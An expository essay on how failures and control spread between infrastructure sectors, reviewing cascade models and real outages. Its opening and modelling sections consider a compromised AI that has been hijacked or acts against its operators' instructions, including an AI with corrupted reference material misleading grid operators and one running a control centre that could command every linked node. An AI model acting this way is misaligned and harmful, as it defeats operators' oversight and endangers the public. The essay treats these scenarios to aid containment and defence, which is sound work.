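# Infrastructure couplings and the spread of a compromised AI's access

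## Loss of service and spread of control: two kinds of cascade

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power, water and telecommunications, whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. These systems depend on one another. A water company needs electricity for its pumps, a grid operator needs data links to its substations, and a bank needs both electricity and data links to clear a payment. Engineers have long studied how a breakdown in one sector disturbs the others, but their work only partly explains how an AI system's control in one sector could spread to another.

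In *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) observe that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative AI and AI agents (systems that act through software tools with some independence) faster than the methods for assuring their safety are maturing. A compromised AI here is either one that an attacker has hijacked or one that acts against its operators' instructions without an attacker. The difference matters a good deal for prevention but less for containment, which means keeping a compromised system's reach within a known boundary and being able to end its access. In both cases, the system's reach depends on the permissions it holds and the connections around it.

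Governments draw up their own lists of critical infrastructure, often by setting thresholds for casualties or economic loss. According to Klaver and Luiijf's *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, most lists include energy, telecommunications and the internet, drinking water, food and health. They add that some of the computing these sectors rely on now falls outside the lists, including cloud services and products that one manufacturer sells to several sectors.

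This computing comes in two types. Information technology (IT) handles office data such as email, billing and personnel records. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. Klaver and Luiijf's examples include power generation, refineries, harbour cranes, lifts and tunnel safety systems. Someone who controls a water company's IT can leak its customers' records or stop its invoices, while someone who controls its OT can operate the pumps.

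### How infrastructures connect

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, sorted the connections between infrastructures into four classes. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, say the scheme is still the most widely used in homeland security. An online course from Penn State World Campus reprints the definitions with the original everyday examples.

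Two infrastructures are physically interdependent when each needs the other's material output. For example, a railway brings coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity. A cyber interdependency exists when the state of an infrastructure depends on information sent through computer and communications networks, as when a railway uses computerised systems to manage the flow of its wagons. Infrastructures are geographically interdependent when they are close enough for a single local event to affect them all. A power line and a fibre-optic cable attached to the same bridge have no influence on each other, but a fire on the bridge can damage both. Logical interdependency covers every other mechanism, usually one involving human decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads become congested.

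The classes overlap, and a single pair of infrastructures can show several of them. In strict usage, a dependency runs one way and an interdependency runs both ways. *Good practices on interdependencies between OES and DSPs* (Moulinos, Drougkas and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, keeps this distinction. "Coupling" is broader and means any link through which the state of one system affects another. A service dependency is a coupling in which one system needs what another supplies, such as electricity or a data link.

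Lewis and Petit place the classes at different levels of an organisation: physical connections at the operations level, cyber connections at the control level, and logical connections at the management level. This is about as close as the standard scheme comes to describing who commands what. The management level has also had the least study. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that the logical class has become a catch-all for "human factors" and that analysts rarely include it in their assessments. This gap matters for studying control because the management activities they list include procurement and partnerships, and decisions of that sort are how two utilities end up with the same contractor looking after their computers.

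### How failures travel

The same 2001 scheme distinguishes three types of failure, which *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) restates. In a cascading failure, a failure in one infrastructure causes components of a second to fail. In an escalating failure, a failure in one infrastructure makes an independent failure in another more severe or slower to repair. The paper's example is the North American blackout of August 2003, in which failed monitoring software kept operators from confining a power line fault before it spread across the grid. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or hazard.

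Power engineers often use "cascading" more narrowly, for the uncontrolled loss of one element after another within a single grid; CIPedia's *Cascading Failure* gives both usages. The definition of common-cause failure that Klaver and Luiijf quote requires the infrastructures to be in the same area. This suits floods and wildfires but fits badly with another cause on their own list, the use of the same vulnerable software, which need not be confined to one area. According to Moulinos and colleagues, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 230,000 systems in over 150 countries, and its victims, including telecommunications and health organisations, had Microsoft Windows in common.

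The tighter the coupling between two systems, the faster and more surely a disturbance crosses from one to the other. SEBoK's *Loose Coupling (glossary)*, an entry in a systems engineering reference work, follows the sociologist Charles Perrow in describing a loosely coupled system as one where events in different parts can occur independently. A tightly coupled system has little slack, and what happens in one part soon affects the next. A telephone exchange with batteries and a full fuel tank is more loosely coupled to the grid than one without them.

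### Outage without command, command without outage

The terms used for failure all describe things that stop working. Suppose a power cut shuts down a telephone exchange. The loss of service has spread from one sector to another, and whoever caused the cut has done real harm. But they have gained no control over the exchange, such as the ability to route a call, read a message or change a setting.

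Suppose that a power company and a telephone company both use a contractor who manages their computers through one administrator account. Whoever obtains that account can issue commands to both companies' computers. Electricity and telephone service continue, so anyone watching for outages would see nothing wrong. This is spread of control, in which someone's ability to issue commands extends from one system to another.

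The shared account fits the 2001 classes poorly because Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly defined a connection as the dependence of one infrastructure's state on something in the other. The two companies here do depend on each other, one for electricity and the other for communications, but the account plays no part in that exchange. It would connect them even if neither needed anything from the other, and years may pass before anyone uses it to cross between them. Even a careful map of service dependencies could leave it out. Thapa and colleagues make a related point about AI, that shared software, common models and reused suppliers can create pathways that do not appear in purely physical models of interdependency.

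Power and communications, the pair that researchers model most often, show how loss of service and spread of control can run in opposite directions. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (Banerjee, Das and Sen, 2017) describes how routers and cell towers need electricity from the grid, while the systems that control substations receive their operating commands over the communications network. Cascade models can treat both dependencies as links whose loss disables something, which is reasonable for studying outages, but only the link that carries instructions matters much for the spread of control.

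Even that link may not spread control, because carrying a command is different from being able to give one. Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, separate information coupling, which concerns the relay points a message passes through, from logical coupling, which lies in the message's content. (Their "logical" is not the "logical" of the 2001 scheme.) They associate the danger of spreading false data or control signals with logical coupling. Whether an intruder who controls a telecommunications carrier would also control its customers therefore depends on whether the intruder could alter or forge messages without the recipients noticing. Evans, Petit and Joyce (2015) draw matching distinctions for data links, where interception harms confidentiality, modification harms integrity, and fabrication harms authenticity. An intruder who can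 only intercept messages gains information, while one who can fabricate messages that the receiving equipment accepts has, in effect, gained command of that equipment.

The line between the two kinds of cascade is sometimes unclear, chiefly where people are in the loop. After modelling accidents, Laprie and colleagues turned to deliberate attacks on a grid's information systems, and found that they had to record both the real state of each infrastructure and its apparent state. In one case they describe, the compromised information system changes the grid's configuration and hides the change. In another, it only shows the operators a false picture, which leads them to make the harmful changes themselves. Technically, no command passes from the information system to the grid in the second case, but the attacker still steers the grid through its operators. Thapa and colleagues sketch a modern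 version in which an AI assistant with corrupted reference material recommends an unsafe action on the grid, and a hurried operator accepts the advice because it looks routine. This seems to be a weak form of control, since it is slower and less certain than direct command and fails when somebody checks.

In Laprie and colleagues' work, the diagram for attacks has the same form as the diagram for accidents, and only the meaning of the states differs. A model of outages may therefore describe the course of an attack quite well without showing who is in command at each step, which is what matters for containment.

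Loss of service and spread of control need different remedies, which sometimes conflict. A backup generator protects a telephone exchange against a power cut but not against a stolen login. Redundancy, the usual answer to loss of service, can even make spread of control easier. A second remote-access link, for example, keeps engineers connected when the first one breaks, but it is also one more link to guard. For estimating harm, it is sensible to group the two kinds of cascade together, because the public suffers from a blackout whatever its cause. Thapa and colleagues' definition of a cross-system cascade does roughly this, covering failures, compromises and bad decisions.

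Outages also affect control. If the people who would shut out a compromised system cannot reach one another or the equipment, the system keeps its access for longer. This is an escalating failure in the standard sense, with an intrusion in place of a broken component.

### Three questions to ask of a coupling

Three questions sort couplings by their importance for containment:

1. Does it carry commands or credentials, or only a service?
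2. How many organisations share it?
3. Can operators cut it, and at what cost?

Credentials belong with commands because whoever copies a credential may be able to use it to issue commands later, over a different connection. A machine credential is a key, token or certificate that software uses to prove its right to access a system. The physical and geographic classes mostly don't matter for the spread of control, since neither coal nor a bridge carries instructions. Some cyber links fall in between. A link that only sends meter readings outward cannot pass on a command, but false readings can mislead whoever relies on them.

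Counting the organisations gives a rough upper limit on how far control could spread in one step, but the direction of control matters as much as the number. Lewis and Petit call a supplier "upstream" of those it serves, as a substation is upstream of a water company's pumps, but control need not run in the same direction as the service. A cloud provider is downstream of the grid for electricity and may be upstream of a grid operator for computing. If the provider lost control of its management plane, the systems from which it configures and commands many customers' machines, all of those customers could be exposed, whereas a compromise of one customer should not ordinarily reach the others. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromise among the upstream suppliers of AI systems can put otherwise independent organisations at risk together. These organisations are often hard to count. In 2018,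 Moulinos and colleagues, who interviewed 25 experts from 11 EU member states, concluded that operators and regulators lacked suitable methods, tools, data and expertise for assessing interdependencies. Their study concerned dependencies that someone actually relies on, and dormant access is presumably harder to count.

The harm done by cutting a connection varies widely. Cutting a service dependency causes the outage that everyone wants to avoid. Withdrawing a login may do no harm, or it may leave a plant without the specialists who monitor it at night. The harm can also spread through what Lewis and Petit call "second-order" dependencies, in which a user relies on a supplier's supplier. Disconnecting a grid operator's data link, for example, could eventually disrupt a hospital that has never heard of it. Design can reduce the harm in advance. Thapa and colleagues recommend what they call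 bounded deployment, in which an AI system has narrow permissions, works behind isolation boundaries, needs human approval for some actions and leaves a way to undo what it has done.

Loose coupling helps for the same reason, so some of the old precautions against outages are also useful against a compromised AI. If a water company can run its pumps by hand for a few days, it can disconnect a contractor it no longer trusts and still supply water. Otherwise its managers will hesitate, and the intruder will keep its access while they decide.

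## How models calculate a cascade between sectors

Managers deciding whether to cut a connection need some idea of how much service would be lost, in their own sector and in others. Engineers estimate these losses with models, and two kinds are especially well known. One tracks lost output from sector to sector, and the other tracks failures from node to node through a pair of networks. Both describe loss of service, and it is fairly clear from their arithmetic why they are of little help with the spread of control.

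### Adding up lost output

The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy as a table of what each industry buys from every other, so that a change in one industry could be followed through the rest. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted the method to infrastructure. Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues (2005), in *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors. I*, then set out the theory of the inoperability input-output model. One advantage, they point out, is that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis already publishes supporting data. The model rests on a single equation:

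`q = A*q + c*`

`q` lists each sector's inoperability, the share of planned output that the sector fails to deliver, from 0 (normal service) to 1 (no service). `A*` is a square table of dependencies. The entry in row i and column j is the inoperability that sector i would suffer if sector j stopped completely, so `A*q` is the loss that each sector takes on from the others. `c*` is the loss that comes from outside.

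That last symbol has different meanings in different papers. Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, use it for a fall in final demand, measured against planned output. Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, use it for the direct effect of an accident, natural disaster or attack. In the example below, which uses the second meaning and invented numbers, an accident directly removes 20% of a region's power supply.

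| Sector affected | Dependence on power | Dependence on telecoms | Direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Telecoms | 0.4 | – | 0 |
| Water | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Each row gives one equation. Power's inoperability is 0.2 plus 0.1 times telecoms' inoperability, and telecoms' inoperability is 0.4 times power's. Substituting the second equation into the first gives power = 0.2 + 0.04 × power, so power's inoperability is 0.2 ÷ 0.96, or about 20.8%. Telecoms' inoperability is 0.4 times this, or about 8.3%. Water's inoperability is half of power's plus a tenth of telecoms', or about 11.3%.

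The same result builds up in rounds. The initial 20% loss of power reduces telecoms by 8% and water by 10%. The telecoms loss then reduces power and water by a further 0.8% each, the extra power loss reduces telecoms and water a little more, and so on. Only 4% of any power loss feeds back to power each time, so the added losses quickly shrink. With many sectors, it is easier to solve for all the losses at once using `q = (I − A*)⁻¹c*`, where `I` is the identity matrix.

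The model is easy to run and explain, but it can't show a sector coping up to some point and then suddenly failing, because doubling the direct loss doubles every other loss. It also ignores the stocks and backup generators that can delay harm, which is why Barker and Santos added inventories. Finally, it relies on economic data, and spending is an imperfect measure of need. A power company may spend very little on a data link that it can't do without. Barker and Santos accept that the approach may miss some of the complexity of infrastructure, but think that the wealth of data and the ease of interpretation more than make up for it.

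Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input-Output Model*, regard the model as a straightforward application of the standard input-output model, though potentially a very relevant one. Oosterhaven (2017), in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model*, is more critical. He argues that it neglects most of the positive indirect effects of a disaster and tends to overestimate the effects it does cover. An example of a positive effect might be a rival supplier gaining the customers a damaged one has lost. He concludes that the model is unsuited to deciding which sectors deserve priority, a use that Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues had recommended. His objection seems serious for ranking industries, but it matters less for a rough estimate of how far a power cut would reduce the water supply.

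### When two networks fall apart together

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents a model that includes the sudden collapse missing from the economic one. It uses percolation theory, which studies how much of a network stays connected as parts of it disappear. The network consists of nodes, such as power stations or computers, and the links between them. Its giant component is the one connected cluster that contains a substantial share of all the nodes. In the model, a node works only while it belongs to this cluster, so a power station cut off from the main grid counts as failed even if it is undamaged.

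The cascade, sometimes called mutual percolation, runs as follows:

1. Pair every node in network A with one node in network B, at random. Each member of a pair needs the other in order to work.
2. Remove a random share of the nodes in A. Their partners in B fail immediately.
3. Find the giant component of what remains of A. All the nodes outside it fail, and so do their partners in B.
4. Do the same in B. Its links run differently from A's, so it breaks up in different places, and the nodes that fail there bring down their partners in A.
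5. Go back to A and repeat until a round produces no new failures.

The nodes still working at the end form a cluster that is connected in both networks.

Buldyrev and colleagues found an exact solution for large random networks, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to have a link. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial removal, k the mean number of links per node beforehand, and S the share of all nodes still working at the end. A node has no link into the working cluster with probability e^(−kS). In a single network, a node works if it survived the removal and has at least one such link:

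`S = p(1 − e^(−kS))`

With two fully interdependent networks, the node and its partner must both have a link into the cluster, so the bracket is squared:

`S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²`

Both equations have the solution S = 0, a dead network. In the single network, another solution appears once p exceeds 1/k, and it grows smoothly from zero. In the second equation, the square makes the right-hand side roughly proportional to S² when S is small. It therefore falls below the left-hand side, so a small cluster cannot sustain itself. A working cluster exists only if p is at least 2.4554/k, and at that point it already contains a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes.

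Suppose that nodes have four links on average. A single network keeps a giant component as long as more than 25% of its nodes survive the initial random removal, but the coupled pair needs about 61%. The pair also collapses abruptly, from about 31% of all nodes working at the threshold to practically none just below it.

The final collapse can come late in a cascade. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in their review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, show simulated networks of 128,000 nodes that lose only a small fraction of their nodes in each round for many rounds and then fall apart. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, suggest that a small effort during this slow stage might stop the cascade.

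Coupling also reverses the usual effect of hubs, the few nodes with very many links. Hubs make random failure less damaging in a single network because they hold the rest together, but in a coupled pair a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has few links. Buldyrev and colleagues therefore found that coupled networks with the same average number of links per node were more fragile when those links were spread more unevenly.

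All this assumes that every node depends on a partner, but some can work without one, such as communications servers with emergency power. Havlin and colleagues also report that the collapse was still abrupt when 80% of the nodes in each network depended on the other network, but gradual when only 10% did. This supports the usual engineering preference for backup supplies and loose coupling.

### Does coupling make blackouts worse?

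Power engineers objected to the percolation model because electrical failures do not spread from neighbour to neighbour. When a line trips, its load shifts to other lines according to the laws of physics, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested whether these physical details matter. They attached a communications network to a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid with a similar layout, removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes with a communications link.

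In the percolation model, more coupling always made the outcome worse. Korkali and colleagues compared it with three models of a "smart grid", in which a control centre uses the communications network to measure overloads and order cuts in supply or demand before the overloads spread. In the first, reliable batteries keep the communications equipment working through a power failure. In the second, the equipment may fail along with the local power supply. In both, more coupling made the grid more robust, and full coupling was best. The third model gave the opposite result, because its generators and loads stopped as soon as their communications nodes failed. Korkali and colleagues consider this case unrealistic because it departs substantially from the industry's design standards.

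Realistic physics alone seems to strengthen the percolation result rather than reverse it. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, added power flows to a pair of coupled networks with 500 nodes each, at first without any control scheme. The result was worse than in the purely connective model, as no large component survived an initial failure of any size.

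The results depended on how the grid was controlled. When Parandehgheibi and colleagues let a controller reduce loads to prevent overloads, the grid coped with small failures but not with an initial failure of more than 10% of the network, because cutting loads also cut power to communications nodes that the generators needed. A better policy kept those nodes supplied, and in many scenarios it served close to the largest load possible. Korkali and colleagues found that links between the networks helped to stop cascades, and they give a similar explanation.

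*Cascades in interdependent flow networks* (Scala, De Sanctis Lucentini and colleagues, 2015) studied a different arrangement, in which two grids can shift load to each other. Gas and electricity are an example, since both can heat homes. Stronger coupling widened the range of loads that both grids could carry safely, but it also widened the range in which both failed together. The range in which only one failed became narrower.

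So coupling has no fixed effect on outages. The effect depends on what the link does, whether each side has backup, and how large the disturbance is. Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and Havlin, think models of this type show how a system could behave but do not predict what a particular system will do. The 61% threshold therefore cannot be used to estimate how much damage a real grid could take.

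### Newer models: partial failure, recovery and better maps

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tries to make the older models less crude. Researchers added recovery time in the 2000s and are still refining it. In each time step of the dynamic inoperability model, each sector closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its current inoperability and the level that its suppliers and any remaining damage would impose on it. In an example from Clavijo Mesa and colleagues (2025), a sector that typically takes 14 days to restore closes about a third of this gap per day. A sector with quick repair crews may still recover slowly because it has to wait for its suppliers.

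Their own contribution is to let the dependency coefficients change with the severity of the failure. They simulated a power network and a water network, both based on standard test systems. Five power nodes supplied the water treatment works, which stopped only if all five failed, so a moderate power failure often left it running. With half the power lost, a fixed coefficient gave a 47% loss of water and the variable one gave 19%, so the fixed coefficient greatly overstated the harm. With 80% of the power lost, both gave 74%. They also estimated that a backup generator at the treatment works would reduce the initial water loss in the severe case from 75% to 45%.

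Ganbold, Webster and Roy (2026), in *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation*, also give equipment a reduced state between working and failed. They based the size and severity of their initial failures on US outage records. In the most damaging scenarios, communications equipment failed about 2.5 times as often as power equipment. However, they ran the scenarios on a standard test grid, so the ratio may reflect how that grid and its communications were connected more than it reflects any real network. The outage records only partly changed their advice on what to protect. Of the 15 components they ranked highest, 12 also appeared in a ranking based on network layout alone, though mostly in a different order.

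The accuracy of any of these models is limited by its map of dependencies. In *An Evidence-First Multi-LLM Framework for Auditable Critical-Infrastructure Dependency Modeling*, Nurjahan, Khatun and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such maps automatically. Three language models read documents from nine infrastructure projects and proposed 3,215 dependencies. The system then checked each proposal against its source passage and found support for 46.8% of them. After further filtering, the researchers compared the remaining proposals with 102 dependencies they had identified by hand. The system had fully recovered only one of those 102 before any human review.

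That figure comes from strict scoring, in which a match required the right names, direction and type of relationship, and from small language models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what the strongest current systems could do. But the same system found 197 of 284 components and other entities under similarly strict rules for names, so listing what a plant contains is evidently much easier than working out what depends on what.

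### Failure spreads in these models, but authority does not

Suppose an intruder takes over the telecoms company in the worked example and keeps every call and data link running. No sector loses output, so `c*` and `q` are zero for every sector. In the percolation model every node stays in the giant component, and in Ganbold and colleagues' simulation all the equipment remains fully operational. These results are correct about service but don't show the intruder's presence.

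Researchers apply such models to attacks. Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues mention a companion paper on attacks against electric power and telecommunications. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues suggest extending their method to cyber links, so that an attack on a node in one infrastructure affects connected nodes in another. But in both cases, the calculation represents the attack as inoperability and passes only inoperability from one sector to the next.

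A model of cascading failure needs more than "failed" nodes relabelled as "compromised" to describe an intrusion. With only that change, an intruder who took one node would automatically take its partner. But relying on a compromised supplier for a service does not give the intruder control of the customer's equipment, as the earlier example of the telephone exchange showed. A failed node also takes its links with it, which is how the network falls apart, whereas a compromised node keeps working and the intruder can use its links. A network that holds together well under random failure may therefore be easy for an intruder to move through. Havlin and colleagues similarly attribute both the internet's stability and the long life of computer viruses on it to the same robustness.

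Coupling that reduces blackouts can also make a compromised AI harder to contain. In smart-grid simulations, Korkali and colleagues got their best results when every grid node had a link to one control centre that chose the best response to each overload. Those links carry commands, so if a compromised AI ran the control centre, it could send harmful instructions to every linked node. The simulations did not cover this case, so their favourable results for coupling should not be applied to containment.

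Even for outages, Clavijo Mesa and colleagues note, data on the effects of dependencies are usually scarce, and several methods rely on expert judgement. Their coefficients for severe failures were well above those in earlier applications, which they attribute to earlier studies averaging mild and severe cases together. In the worked example, a difference of this size, such as raising water's dependence on power from 0.5 to 0.9, would increase the loss of water from 11.3% to 19.6%.

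The usual sources can fail to show access at all. Economic accounts record what a utility pays a contractor, but the payment may look the same whether the contractor's staff visit in person or hold an administrator account. Nurjahan and colleagues helpfully include control among their types of dependency, but their system only accepts dependencies between components of the same project. This rule sensibly prevents confusion between two pumps with similar names, but it also means that a contractor who serves two utilities would appear as two unconnected contractors.

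The other large omission is the attacker's choice of targets. Buldyrev and colleagues remove nodes at random. Havlin and colleagues describe random removal as imitating either a failure or a malicious attack, but it imitates only an attack whose targets are picked blindly. Valdez and colleagues describe an overload model in which, for networks with a few heavily connected nodes, a random first failure usually causes no cascade, while losing the most heavily loaded node shrinks the working network significantly. A low average loss from random failures can therefore be a poor guide to the damage an adversary could do.

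Modellers can partly correct for this by removing the most important nodes first. But a node's importance for service differs from its importance for control. A rarely used administrator account carries almost no load, and its loss might go unnoticed for months, but it could be more useful to an intruder than a busy substation. An adversary can also choose when to act, and may prefer to wait.

### What a model of control would need

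A model of how control spreads would have to record separately whether each system is working and who can command it. Its links would represent permissions and credentials, each with a direction and a description of what it allows. A dormant permission would count as much as one used daily. A credential that works at ten organisations would have to connect all ten at once, because its holder can reach each one without going through the others.

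Recovery would also require engineers to find out what access an intruder holds and withdraw it. Repairing or reconnecting equipment restores service, but a plant can be back at full output while the intruder still has a working login. Time to detection and time to revocation would therefore matter at least as much as repair time. So would human behaviour, including where the adversary chooses to act and whether operators notice, hesitate or accept a false picture of events.

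The outage models would still be useful here, because withdrawing access can interrupt service. If disconnecting a supplier cut a power company's output by a tenth, the inoperability equation could take that tenth as a direct loss and give a rough estimate of the resulting loss in each sector.

Getting the data is probably the harder problem. Many separate organisations hold the access records, and they have good reason not to pool them, since a complete map of who can command what would be extremely useful to an attacker. Nurjahan and colleagues chose language models that can run on an operator's own machines partly because infrastructure documents contain sensitive details. A map of permissions would need at least as much care, so it may be more realistic for each organisation to map its own access than for anyone to assemble a national map.

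## Electricity and telecommunications: how far outages have travelled

Records of real outages are needed to show how often failures spread between sectors and how far they get, because models can show only how they might spread. The best-known counts draw on a database kept by the Dutch research organisation TNO. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a daily updated collection of more than 4,500 serious disruptions worldwide, taken from news reports. The coders noted which sector each disruption hit and whether it had started a cascade, resulted from one or stood alone. A link between two sectors therefore entered the data only if a journalist had mentioned it.

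### What the news reports show

In *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011) found that cascades were not rare, but most stopped quickly, and they followed a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications. Luiijf and colleagues similarly found that fewer sectors drove cascades than many models suggested. News reports hardly ever described two sectors disrupting each other. Experts at the time were more alarmed, and thought of cascades as potentially catastrophic and extremely hard to predict.

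Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, add that failures seldom reached organisations four or five steps from where they began. Most of the effects crossed into other sectors, which they think is reasonable because energy and telecommunications companies supply so many sectors directly. A power cut can disrupt shops, trains and hospitals at once without any of them passing the disruption to another.

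A rough rate comes from a British subset of the data, in which 19 of 125 incidents, or about 15%, spread to another infrastructure (Bloomfield, Chozos and Nobles, 2009, *Infrastructure interdependency analysis*). The paper also gives a total of 203 British incidents, which would make the rate about 9%, but doesn't explain how the two totals relate. Its statistical model, fitted to the data, predicts that incidents become rarer almost exponentially as the number of affected infrastructures grows. That number includes repeats, so a failure that crosses to a second infrastructure and then returns to the first counts as three.

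Rates based on press reports can be too high or too low. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that people document small incidents poorly or not at all. If most of the missing incidents stayed within one sector, the true share that spread is lower than 15%. But a reporter may describe a failed water pump without learning that a power cut stopped it, and that cascade would go uncounted. Many of the utility companies and operators that Bloomfield and colleagues consulted had found dependencies that surprised them, even though they knew the subject well.

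The 2010 analysis also stops at June 2009, before most organisations had moved much of their computing to cloud providers. Newer counts are narrower. According to Lisboeta News' *Anacom reports a 6% increase in security incidents in 2025, reaching 87* (2026), Portugal's communications regulator, Anacom, recorded 87 telecommunications incidents in 2025, mostly from outside causes such as power cuts and natural events. This fits the older finding that failures often spread from electricity to telecommunications. But the count covers one sector in one small country, in a year with an exceptional blackout, so it can't show whether cascades in general have become more common.

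Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings weakened the case for more intrusive public oversight of infrastructure. That seems fair for ordinary outages, but a few years of records are little help in judging very rare events, which may do most of the harm. The data is no guide to intrusions, because journalists would have no outage to report if an intruder didn't interrupt service.

### Italy 2003 and the loop between power and communications

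The blackout that hit nearly all of Italy on 28 September 2003 would be an important exception if sectors rarely disrupt each other in both directions. Buldyrev and colleagues used it to introduce their percolation model. In their account, power station shutdowns caused internet nodes to fail, which then caused more power stations to shut down. *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2014) also cites the blackout, directly after describing failures that pass recursively from one network to another.

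The collapse can be explained without such a loop. Italy was importing a lot of electricity that night when a line in Switzerland failed, and a second Swiss line failed about 25 minutes later. Italy's other links to its neighbours then overloaded and disconnected within seconds, and its grid collapsed about three minutes after the second failure. The European grid operators investigated and attributed the collapse to electrical causes and a slow response to the first failure. The separation at the border kept the rest of Europe supplied, and electricity had returned to all of Italy by that evening.

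Three minutes is also very little time for a failure to spread to the communications network and back, since telecommunications equipment with working batteries would still have been running. Such a loop may have operated somewhere on a small scale, but the blackout is weak evidence that two networks can destroy each other by rapidly passing failures back and forth.

Slower feedback loops are better documented. Ouyang (2014), in *Review on modeling and simulation of interdependent critical infrastructure systems*, looked at six disasters between 1998 and 2010, including an ice storm, an earthquake and the North American blackout of 2003. Power cuts interrupted mobile phone service, which made it harder to coordinate repairs to the power system. Operators who lost communications also could not observe parts of their power or water systems, and some of those parts failed as a result. Bloomfield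 and colleagues describe an even smaller loop during the British floods of 2007. In parts of Hull, floodwater cut the electricity to the pumps protecting the city, and the flooding got worse.

In most of these cases, a failure lasted longer or spread further because engineers could not see a fault or reach a colleague. In the standard terminology, this is mostly escalation.

A small incident in Rome in 2004, which Stergiopoulos and colleagues use as a worked example, shows how losing communications affects a power company. A burst pipe flooded an important telecommunications building, and the water kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries. An airport closed check-in, and banks and post offices had delays. The local power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its equipment, but nobody else gained that control. Stergiopoulos and colleagues list no power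 cut among the effects.

### Canada 2022: one core network, many customers

More than 12 million customers of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, lost service in an outage during which the electricity stayed on. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, dates the outage from 4:58 a.m. on 8 July 2022 to 7:00 a.m. the next day.

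The 2022 Rogers outage began in the core network, the central routers that carry all of the company's traffic. According to the business newspaper BIV, a configuration error during an upgrade flooded these routers with data and crashed them. iPhone in Canada's *CRTC Report Explains the ‘Catastrophic’ Rogers Outage from 2022* (2024) explains that mobile and fixed-line services shared the core, so both failed together. Customers who had bought a mobile phone and a home connection from Rogers so that each could back up the other lost both. The outage also affected the financial sector, because Interac, which handles electronic payments and transfers between Canadian banks, relied on Rogers.

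The outage affected only the company's own customers and those who depended on them. Rival carriers, which ran their own cores, kept working. Service returned only as engineers repaired the core, and the outage slowed them down because they managed the routers over the failed network and many of their phones depended on it too.

No attacker was involved, but the incident gives a fair idea of how much harm someone with control of one core network could do. Authorized staff made a single mistaken change that disconnected a large part of the country. Carrying its customers' traffic still did not give Rogers control of their computers. The mistake cut off Interac, for example, but Rogers staff could not have used the connection to approve a payment. An intruder in the same position could have caused the same outage, but would have needed further access to do more than interrupt or tamper with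 traffic.

### Spain and Portugal 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 is the best recent test of how far a power failure travels, because it cut all power to Spain and Portugal in the middle of a working day. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, presents the final report of a panel of 49 experts. The panel found several interacting causes, most of them related to voltage control in Spain. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to protect themselves, which raised it further and caused more to disconnect.

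The three large losses of generation that the panel identifies occurred within 20 seconds. Within four seconds of the last one, Spain's alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic defence systems in Spain and Portugal cut off some customers, the usual remedy for too little generation, but the underlying problem was excess voltage, which reducing demand does not fix. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the whole cascade lasted about 90 seconds and the two countries lost roughly 31,500 megawatts of load.

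The separation from France kept the outage from spreading to the rest of Europe, as Italy's separation had done in 2003. A small area of southern France lost power briefly, and the panel found no disturbance beyond it.

Telephone networks failed much more slowly. Batteries keep Portuguese mobile base stations running for two to eight hours, and generators support the stations that operators consider critical, according to *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, an article from the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw requests from one Portuguese mobile network more than double when the power went out, as people looked for news on their phones. Over the next several hours, requests fell to about half the volume of the week before.

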